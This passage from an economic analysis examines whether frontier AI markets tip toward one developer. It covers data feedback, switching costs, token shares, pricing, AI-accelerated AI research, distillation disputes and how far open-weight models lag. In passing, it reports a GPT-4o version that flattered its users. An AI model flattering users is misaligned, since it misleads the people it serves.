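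Hopkins and colleagues argued that a model must also improve soon enough for users to notice and for others to join them. They thought updates every few weeks, the norm for chatbots in 2023, might be too slow.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, tried to find the point at which data feedback makes a market tip. In their model, a developer's stock of useful data grows with the requests it serves and goes stale at a constant rate. They conclude that several developers can coexist as long as the rate of gathering data is low enough relative to the rate at which it goes stale, and that beyond a threshold one developer takes the whole market. Their condition for tipping is

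(ηQ ÷ μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ.

Here η is the useful data gained per request, Q is the number of requests, μ is the rate at which data goes stale, and D is the stock of data. θ measures how readily customers move to a better model, N is the number of developers, γ(1 − α) measures how much data improves a model, and δ is the strength of the force pulling developers back together.

This formula doesn't support the conclusion. In a steady state, as much data comes in as goes stale, so ηQ equals μD and the first factor is always 1. Gathering data faster gives every developer a larger stock but leaves the condition unchanged. With Zhang and Zhang's figures for a market of four developers, the other factors multiply to about 1.6, and the market tips whenever δ is below that. Customers' readiness to move to a better model then matters more than the volume of data. Zhang and Zhang support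 the threshold only with simulations, so it is still unclear how strongly real developers learn from their users.

Goldstein and Salib argue that data from users no longer matters much. Developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems whose answers can be checked. This method produced reasoning models. It requires good problems and virtual environments for the model to work in, and engineers can build both without customers. Training on users' preferences can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib cite a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, a problem OpenAI had to address in April 2025.

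This is a good reply to the argument about chat data, but records of AI agents at work are different. A programmer who gives a coding agent a task supplies a realistic problem, an environment and often a checkable result, such as whether the program passes its tests. Goldstein and Salib consider these inputs the most important. They discuss a related case, in which a model learns electrical work by watching video and directing a person on site, but they doubt that the volume of data would be the scarce factor.

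Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shown that an AI developer can learn quickly from how people use its product. In September 2025 it reported that it retrained its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Autocomplete is much narrower than the work of a coding agent, and the benefit went to Cursor, which could see what programmers did with each suggestion, as a supplier of API access often can't. As of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also didn't train on API customers' data by default, so they were more likely to learn from users of their own coding products.

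If frontier models gain a lot from user data from agents, the developers with the most popular agents would have an advantage that engineers elsewhere would find hard to reproduce. How much the models gain is still unclear, so Goldstein and Salib's claim that user data is nearly irrelevant is too strong for agents, even if it holds for chat.

### Memory, integrations and lock-in

Switching costs are the mechanism that most clearly applies to API access. A company may have tuned its instructions to one model, connected that model to its databases and put it through a security review. An assistant may also have built up a long memory of the company's work. The OECD expects cybersecurity concerns to raise switching costs as agents become part of companies' IT systems, and to favour large suppliers that can sell AI and security software together.

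Lock-in makes customers more profitable but does not necessarily tip the market toward one supplier. A supplier with many locked-in customers gains more by charging them a high price than by cutting its price to win new ones, so a newcomer can undercut it. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, which on its own tends to shrink large market shares and enlarge small ones. Klemperer also reports that switching costs raise profits in most models. Developers could therefore earn more from lock-in without legal protection.

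Suppliers may give up much of this profit in advance to win customers. Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* lists introductory offers, low early prices and price wars as the usual methods. In August 2025, for example, xAI launched a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that programmers could use for free in the popular tool Roo Code. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets suppliers' pricing more generally as a sign that they put growth ahead of short-term profit. If that is right, their recent margins understate what they could earn from the same customers later.

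Open weights limit lock-in because a customer who dislikes one host can usually move to another that runs the same model, or run its own copy. Changing to a different open model is harder, since the customer has to test everything again and repeat any fine-tuning.

### Turnover and market shares

The leaders of early 2025 did not pull away from their rivals on OpenRouter, as they should have if these mechanisms were strong enough to tip the market for API access. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share of tokens reached 50% in early 2025, but Google then overtook it and held just over 40% by the middle of the year. xAI took a large share from both after launching Grok Code Fast 1. By December, the ten most popular models accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

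OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers across the whole market switch, because the service makes switching unusually easy, its customers are disproportionately young companies, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar applications directly. But the OECD's broader figures also suggest that the market shifts readily. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and such a position usually lasted only a few months.

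Individual uses are more concentrated than the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89 to 11 between two firms.

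This is roughly what the tipping condition would predict, since customers with the same task probably differ less in their tastes. But a model can also win most translators by being cheap and good enough. Programming suggests that customers aren't necessarily locked in even when most of them use the same company's models. Successive Claude models led in programming for much of 2025, until Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead within weeks of its release.

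A developer's share of tokens can also differ widely from its share of revenue. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that OpenAI served 1.28 trillion tokens to OpenRouter's customers on 26 August 2026 and billed $3.26 million for them. Claude Platform on AWS, one of several services that supply Anthropic's models, served a fifth as many tokens but billed more than half as much. A developer can therefore lose token share and still earn enough from customers who pay more per token.

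### Prices and differentiation

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Customers used the savings to buy better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed about the same.

Goldstein and Salib use the wrong starting date in their example of falling prices. They write that OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025 and that its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 in August, an eightfold fall in about eight months. But OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini in January. It released o3 in April at $10 and cut the price to $2 in June. The eightfold fall therefore took less than four months, and most of it came from repricing the same model. A comparison starting in January would use o1, which cost $15, and show a twelvefold fall.

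The correction strengthens their point about input prices, but OpenAI charged more for output from GPT-5 ($10 per million tokens) than from o3 after the June cut ($8). A customer who sent three input tokens for every output token would have paid almost the same for either model.

Price cuts like the one for o3 are unusual among closed models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, weighted by usage, closed models changed price in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Open models were also about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same test scores, yet their share of tokens was only 25% in December 2025, down from a peak of 45% in August. (The August figure conflicts with the study's introduction, which puts the share consistently below 30%.) Customers who use closed models may value qualities that the tests don't measure, distrust the cheaper suppliers or find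 it too much trouble to switch.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found the same puzzle among closed models. In April 2025, customers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more ($3 per million tokens, against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4%, against 72.9%). Claude 3.7's release drew usage from the older Claude 3.5, while usage of competing models did not obviously change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, grew rapidly without visibly reducing usage of the models Fradkin compared it with.

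These customers left Claude 3.5 within weeks, but they were less willing to change suppliers. They may prefer how Claude writes code, which would make t large, or they may find it troublesome to adapt their tools to another company's model. Fradkin leaves the question open, and before-and-after comparisons of a few releases can't show which explanation is right. Either one would help keep the market shared and let a developer charge more than its costs without having the best model.

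Even companies that host identical open weights don't compete on price alone. Demirer and colleagues found large differences in price and speed between hosts of the same model. When a host cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by only about 1.1%. Taken literally, this means a host could charge about ten times its marginal cost, which seems implausible given how cheap open models are. The figure probably captures only the response over a few days, before most customers have compared prices, and OpenRouter's automatic routing affects it too. But it suggests that the ruinous price war expected between sellers of identical goods takes time to develop.

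### Multi-homing

Tipping is less likely when customers use several suppliers at once, a practice called multi-homing. These customers don't have to give up one product's network to join another's, so a larger network draws fewer of them away from smaller rivals.

Fradkin found that two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat applications each sent requests to a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both coding tools, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. The tools support several suppliers, which keeps switching costs low, but the data don't measure how many individual customers use more than one, since each user could be loyal to a single model.

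In Demirer and colleagues' records for individual companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still sent over 90% of their requests to one model, a pattern the researchers interpret as experimentation. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a company that used two of them would count as multi-homing even though it had only one supplier. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many customers divide their business between rival developers.

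A customer can put pressure on its main supplier by giving even a small share of its business to a competitor. A company that sends 95% of its requests to one developer can leave quickly after a price rise if it has used the other 5% to test a replacement.

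## AI systems that speed up AI research

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, which is probably the strongest reason to expect increasing returns in frontier AI. Data feedback requires customers, but a developer can use a model for research without ever releasing it. At the extreme, AI systems would design their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The first developer to achieve this might pull away from its rivals, or the whole industry might move faster with the same companies still close together.

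### The feedback model

In economists' standard model of research, more effort speeds up progress, while past progress makes new ideas harder to find. Let A be the level of a developer's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing. Let I be its research input, which includes people's work and the chips they use for experiments. Then

growth rate of A = k × I^L × A^(−B),

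where k is a constant. L measures how strongly extra input speeds up research, and B measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If B is 1, doubling A halves its growth rate unless input rises.

In this model, when humans do the research and research input grows by a steady percentage each year, software growth settles at roughly L/B times that percentage instead of accelerating indefinitely. With L/B at 1.2, input growth of 10% a year supports software growth of about 12% a year.

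Now suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling A doubles the research input. I then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(L − B).

If L/B is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is less than 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than AI's research input.

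The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if B is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/B = 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| L/B = 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| L/B = 1.2, fixed supply of chips for experiments | 12 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 | 36.4 |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, so something outside the model would have to stop the process before then.

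Estimates of L/B fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), estimated it at a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it is probably above 1 for AI software. Davidson's later forecasts with Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether the ratio is above or below 1.

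The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally. Research input is then the square root of the product of labour and computing. If AI labour rises with A but the supply of chips stays fixed, input rises only with the square root of A, and L/B has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. In the last row of the table, a process that would otherwise have accelerated slows down.

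Even this version may be too generous, since it assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu tested that assumption in 2025 with data from four leading developers. They found that labour and computing substituted for each other either well or hardly at all, depending on how they set up the estimate.

### How much research AI does now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on each task and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). This length, called the model's time horizon, doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities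 are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly.

Unlike much research, the original tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

Records of real research work show lower success rates. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks that its researchers gave them. Between March and October 2026, the share they completed without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that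 serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such records that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures more than 30 times as long. Part of the difference is because METR times people new to a project, while a developer's own researchers know their code and work faster.

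OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), to $2,400 in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day in October. By mid-August, the research organisation was already running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

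### How much faster research has become

Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their finding that the pace on Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

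Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates how much help researchers would need to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each supplied half of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and experiments are equally important, researchers' effective labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase.

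Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, reporting that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already said that even a fourfold speed-up of everything staff do was very unlikely. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code, but its *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

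A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller gain. Researchers there said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as a full team without them, agents multiply each person's work by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Under Cotra's assumption of equal importance, the answer about computing gives 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. These answers could understate the gain if people were reluctant to trade away colleagues, or if some pictured falling back on older agents instead of none, but 1.7 is still far below ten.

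OpenAI's overall pace fits the smaller estimate better. On a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, OpenAI found only a small increase, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The difference between the companies may be real, but METR warns that Anthropic's baseline may have been unusually low, and Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

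New training methods can also speed up progress without any feedback from AI systems into AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily apply reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, but it's less likely that the gain is as large as its staff believe. Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that L/B is above 1. When AI takes over a larger share of research, research input jumps and progress speeds up for a while at any value of L/B. Showing that the feedback sustains itself would require progress to keep accelerating after AI had taken over most of the work, without a matching increase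 in chips. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in that view.

### When a lead grows

Faster progress across the industry doesn't necessarily widen the gap between developers. Suppose two developers have equal staff and chips, share nothing, and use only their own models for research, but one starts six months earlier. The follower then repeats the leader's path six months late, and the lead stays at six months however much the models speed up research.

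The lead in capability can still change, because it equals the progress the leader made in the last six months. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month lead is worth twice as much to customers. So the lead in capability grows if L/B is above 1 and shrinks if L/B is below 1.

Imitation works against this widening. If the follower also learns from the leader, a small gap grows only when imitation alone would take longer than

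T ÷ (L − B)

to halve it, where T is the time in which software doubles. Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a given model halves every eight months suggests a T of about eight months. With B at 1 and L at 1.2, a follower keeps up if it can halve the gap within 40 months. If software progress becomes three times as fast, it has about 13 months. At the top of Davidson's range, where L is 3.6, the same tripling leaves it one month, and hardly any competitor could copy that fast. These figures assume that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet, so imitation should have more time than this at present.

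Unequal access to models would widen the gap. When a developer sells its best model, engineers at rival companies can use it in their own research, whereas a withheld model helps only its owner. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and 80,000 Hours notes that all three were better than any public model. Staff using the most capable one reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that is accurate, a rival with nothing better than Mythos 5 has half the effective labour per researcher, and by Cotra's square-root rule its software improves about 70% as fast.

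Unreleased models give the leading developers less of an advantage over one another, since they all have them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points to a further gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and its next internal model. The advantage is larger over fast followers, including the makers of open-weight models, who can use only the models they can buy or build.

A developer that spends three months testing a model for safety before release loses three months of sales, but it can use the model for its own research during that time. Its research lead may even grow, because rivals have to wait for access. If the delay also covers internal use, the developer loses the research benefit as well as the sales.

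Differences in computing power could widen the gap for longer than a withheld model could, because competitors can copy ideas but can't copy a data centre. A developer with more revenue can buy more chips for experiments and for running agents. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If those rates had continued, the companies' computing budgets would soon have diverged. But Anthropic's 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 comes to less than fivefold a year, much closer to OpenAI's earlier rate.

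Knowledge spreads easily between AI developers because software improvements are often ideas that one researcher can explain to another, and researchers change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Anthropic's reasons for secrecy suggest that its rivals could use such knowledge. It told METR that the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them risked giving others a roadmap, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. If developers publish less as their research becomes more valuable, followers will imitate them more slowly at a time when they need to do so faster.

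### Leads in 2026

The available evidence doesn't show one developer pulling ahead of the others in 2026. If Naam is right that much of Anthropic's acceleration went into catching up, its faster progress at first narrowed the gap between the leading developers. Anthropic would pull ahead only if it kept progressing faster after it caught up. The OECD found that developers usually held a leading combination of quality and price for only a few months, which also suggests that leads are short, at least among models on sale.

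Internal leads are harder to see. thezvi observes that the scores of public models alone would support the view that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so a growing lead could stay hidden in the same way. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, although this shows competitors more clearly where it stands. The scores are hard to compare across companies because developers prepare text and training data differently.

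Anthropic has argued that if it alone stopped development, it would only change who leads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. This suggests that Anthropic does not expect its lead to survive a pause.

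## Copying, fine-tuning and open weights

A developer with the best model has to sell access to earn money from it, and competitors with access can train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. They can also fine-tune a model, which means taking weights that another developer has published and training them a little further. Or they can wait until training is cheaper and reach the same level by themselves. Each route lets a follower avoid a different part of the leader's spending, and a law against copying would not stop all of them.

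### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can distil any model it can reach through an API. The new model (the student) learns how the original (the teacher) responds to the questions someone asks it. The competitor doesn't get the teacher's weights, training data or the methods used to produce it.

The outputs used for distillation are cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5, these would cost $1 million. The competitor must still pay to train its own model, but Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing needed for broad ability several-fold. Savings on a single subject can be much larger.

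DeepSeek tested how much of a model's ability carries over to a student by training several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. The table gives the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
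|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA, so how closely a copy matches the original depends on the test. The smallest student scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

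Distillation also can't replace all of a competitor's own training. Epoch notes that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well, so a competitor still has to build the environments for it. Leading developers can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The original model's safeguards also may not carry over to the distilled model.

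### Fine-tuning published weights

A company that fine-tunes published weights benefits from the original developer's training and pays only for the extra training. In March 2023, a team at Stanford turned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models into a chat assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. Most of that money paid for 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model, so Alpaca was also a case of distillation. Two years later, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen chips, or about seven chip-hours, and the resulting model, s1, outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

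Results this cheap are narrow, because a short fine-tuning run mostly brings out abilities that the original model already has. Longer runs cost more, but the company doing the fine-tuning still avoids paying for pre-training. It doesn't acquire the data, chips or research staff needed to build the next model, so it depends on others continuing to publish model weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open weights in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model only through an API. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example.

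A developer that keeps its weights closed is exposed to fine-tuning only indirectly, when someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model. Newcomers can then fine-tune that model and enter the market for very little money, even if they have never used the leader's API. A company that distills the leader's model and publishes the result can therefore lower the cost of entry for hundreds of others.

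### Catching up independently

Followers also benefit from learning that something is possible. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. They could reconstruct much of the method from public information and hire people who already knew it.

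Followers still have to pay for experiments and a training run. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer (now called Z.ai), used much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so they still had to pay for research despite imitating others. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the leader continued to improve. Leaders can also learn from followers, especially those that publish their weights.

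Independent progress is hard to distinguish from copying. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index of capabilities, within the margin of error of GPT-5's 150. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, the time between the two releases explains a factor of only 1.6. The remaining sevenfold difference could reflect distillation, Moonshot's own inventions, training aimed at public tests or a mistaken estimate for GPT-5.

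### The DeepSeek and Kimi disputes

DeepSeek calculated its $5.58 million figure for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. That covers the training run but not the research before it. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in a joint advisory that the figure also leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek acquired through malicious distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

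Adding the price of the outputs would barely change the figure. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. If they were as long as MiniMax's, based on Epoch's estimate, they contained about 1.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $12,000 at GPT-5's price. DeepSeek may have saved far more on research, but that is much harder to measure. The agencies say its campaigns began in late 2024, and V3 came out that December, so distillation may have contributed more to later models than to V3.

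In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Axios, OpenAI also reported large-scale distillation by Chinese companies in early 2026.

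These numbers measure use of Claude, and its effect on the Chinese models is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. By that estimate, MiniMax's 100 billion would be more than enough and DeepSeek's 1.2 billion would fall well short, though a small amount of well-chosen data can still help. Anthropic concludes that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. This conclusion helps Anthropic's case for restricting chip exports to China, since cheap Chinese progress would otherwise suggest that the restrictions don't work.

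The dispute grew when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model yet. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Moonshot charged customers a fraction of what the American models cost, and within days it stopped accepting new users because it had run out of computing capacity.

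Kratsios then said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, since a model can learn to do this from Claude's answers on public websites. The dates also raise doubts. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some industry experts thought Fable had been on sale too briefly to be the main source of K3's abilities. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. Even if Moonshot did not distill Fable, it could have distilled earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

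The Chinese companies have said little. Moonshot hadn't publicly answered the accusation about K3 a day after Kratsios made it. The September advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and none of them responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, but acknowledged that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The Chinese government has rejected the American accusations as baseless and attributes the country's progress to its own research and investment. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

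### How far behind open weights are

Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, published in May 2026, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher to count as caught up, the lag is six months.

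Epoch's newer estimates of the lag between open-weight and frontier models are longer, and each covers a single subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

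Researchers have reached different but compatible findings about the trend. Epoch's four months is slightly longer than the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models caught up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, then 4.8 and 6 months to match two closed models that opened the era of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues measured only the time taken to match the first models of an era, while Epoch averaged the lag over every day, so its figure also reflects the models that closed developers released later.

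The true lag is probably longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can train towards public questions, which is also why Epoch thinks its own figure may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks but still preferred Fable for their daily work.

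### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month above its running costs until followers match it. The developer needs a lead of

$3 billion ÷ $400 million = 7.5 months

to recover its money. The estimates of the open-weight lag fall on both sides of that. If competition then pushes the price down to running costs, a four-month lead produces a loss of $1.4 billion and a twelve-month lead a profit of $1.8 billion.

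Prices may not fall that far. Customers have kept buying closed models even when much cheaper open ones had the same test scores, so the table also shows a case where the model earns $100 million a month after followers arrive, until it goes out of use.

| Lead | Nothing earned after followers arrive | $100 million a month until month 12 | $100 million a month until month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −$1.4 billion | −$0.6 billion | $0 |
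| 6 months | −$0.6 billion | $0 | +$0.6 billion |
| 12 months | +$1.8 billion | +$1.8 billion | +$2.4 billion |

A developer that keeps a quarter of its monthly earnings after copies arrive breaks even on a six-month lead if the model sells for a year, and on a four-month lead if it sells for eighteen months. So whether a frontier model can pay for itself depends about as much on customer loyalty after the copies arrive as on how quickly they arrive. The example leaves out interest and assumes full sales from the first day, both of which favour the developer. It also treats open-weight models as the only competition, although another closed developer may catch up sooner.

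How much testing before release shortens a developer's lead depends on how rivals catch up. If a developer with a six-month lead holds back a finished model for three months, a rival working independently keeps catching up, and the developer has only three months of sales before the rival matches its model. A company that depends on distilling the model can't start until it is released, so the delay doesn't shorten the developer's lead over that company. The difference can be large, since Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

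The same assumptions give a rough value for stopping distillation. Suppose distillation saves a follower two thirds of the computing it would otherwise need, which fits Epoch's "several-fold". If the follower's budget triples each year and the cost of a given model halves every eight months, the follower can afford about 8.5 times as much effective computing each year. Without distillation, it would need about six months to make up for the lost saving. A perfect ban would therefore extend a four-month lead to ten months and turn the leader's loss of $1.4 billion into a profit of $1 billion. A real ban would achieve less, because many of the companies accused of distillation are in China and a determined buyer can get outputs through a third party.

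### What the law already forbids

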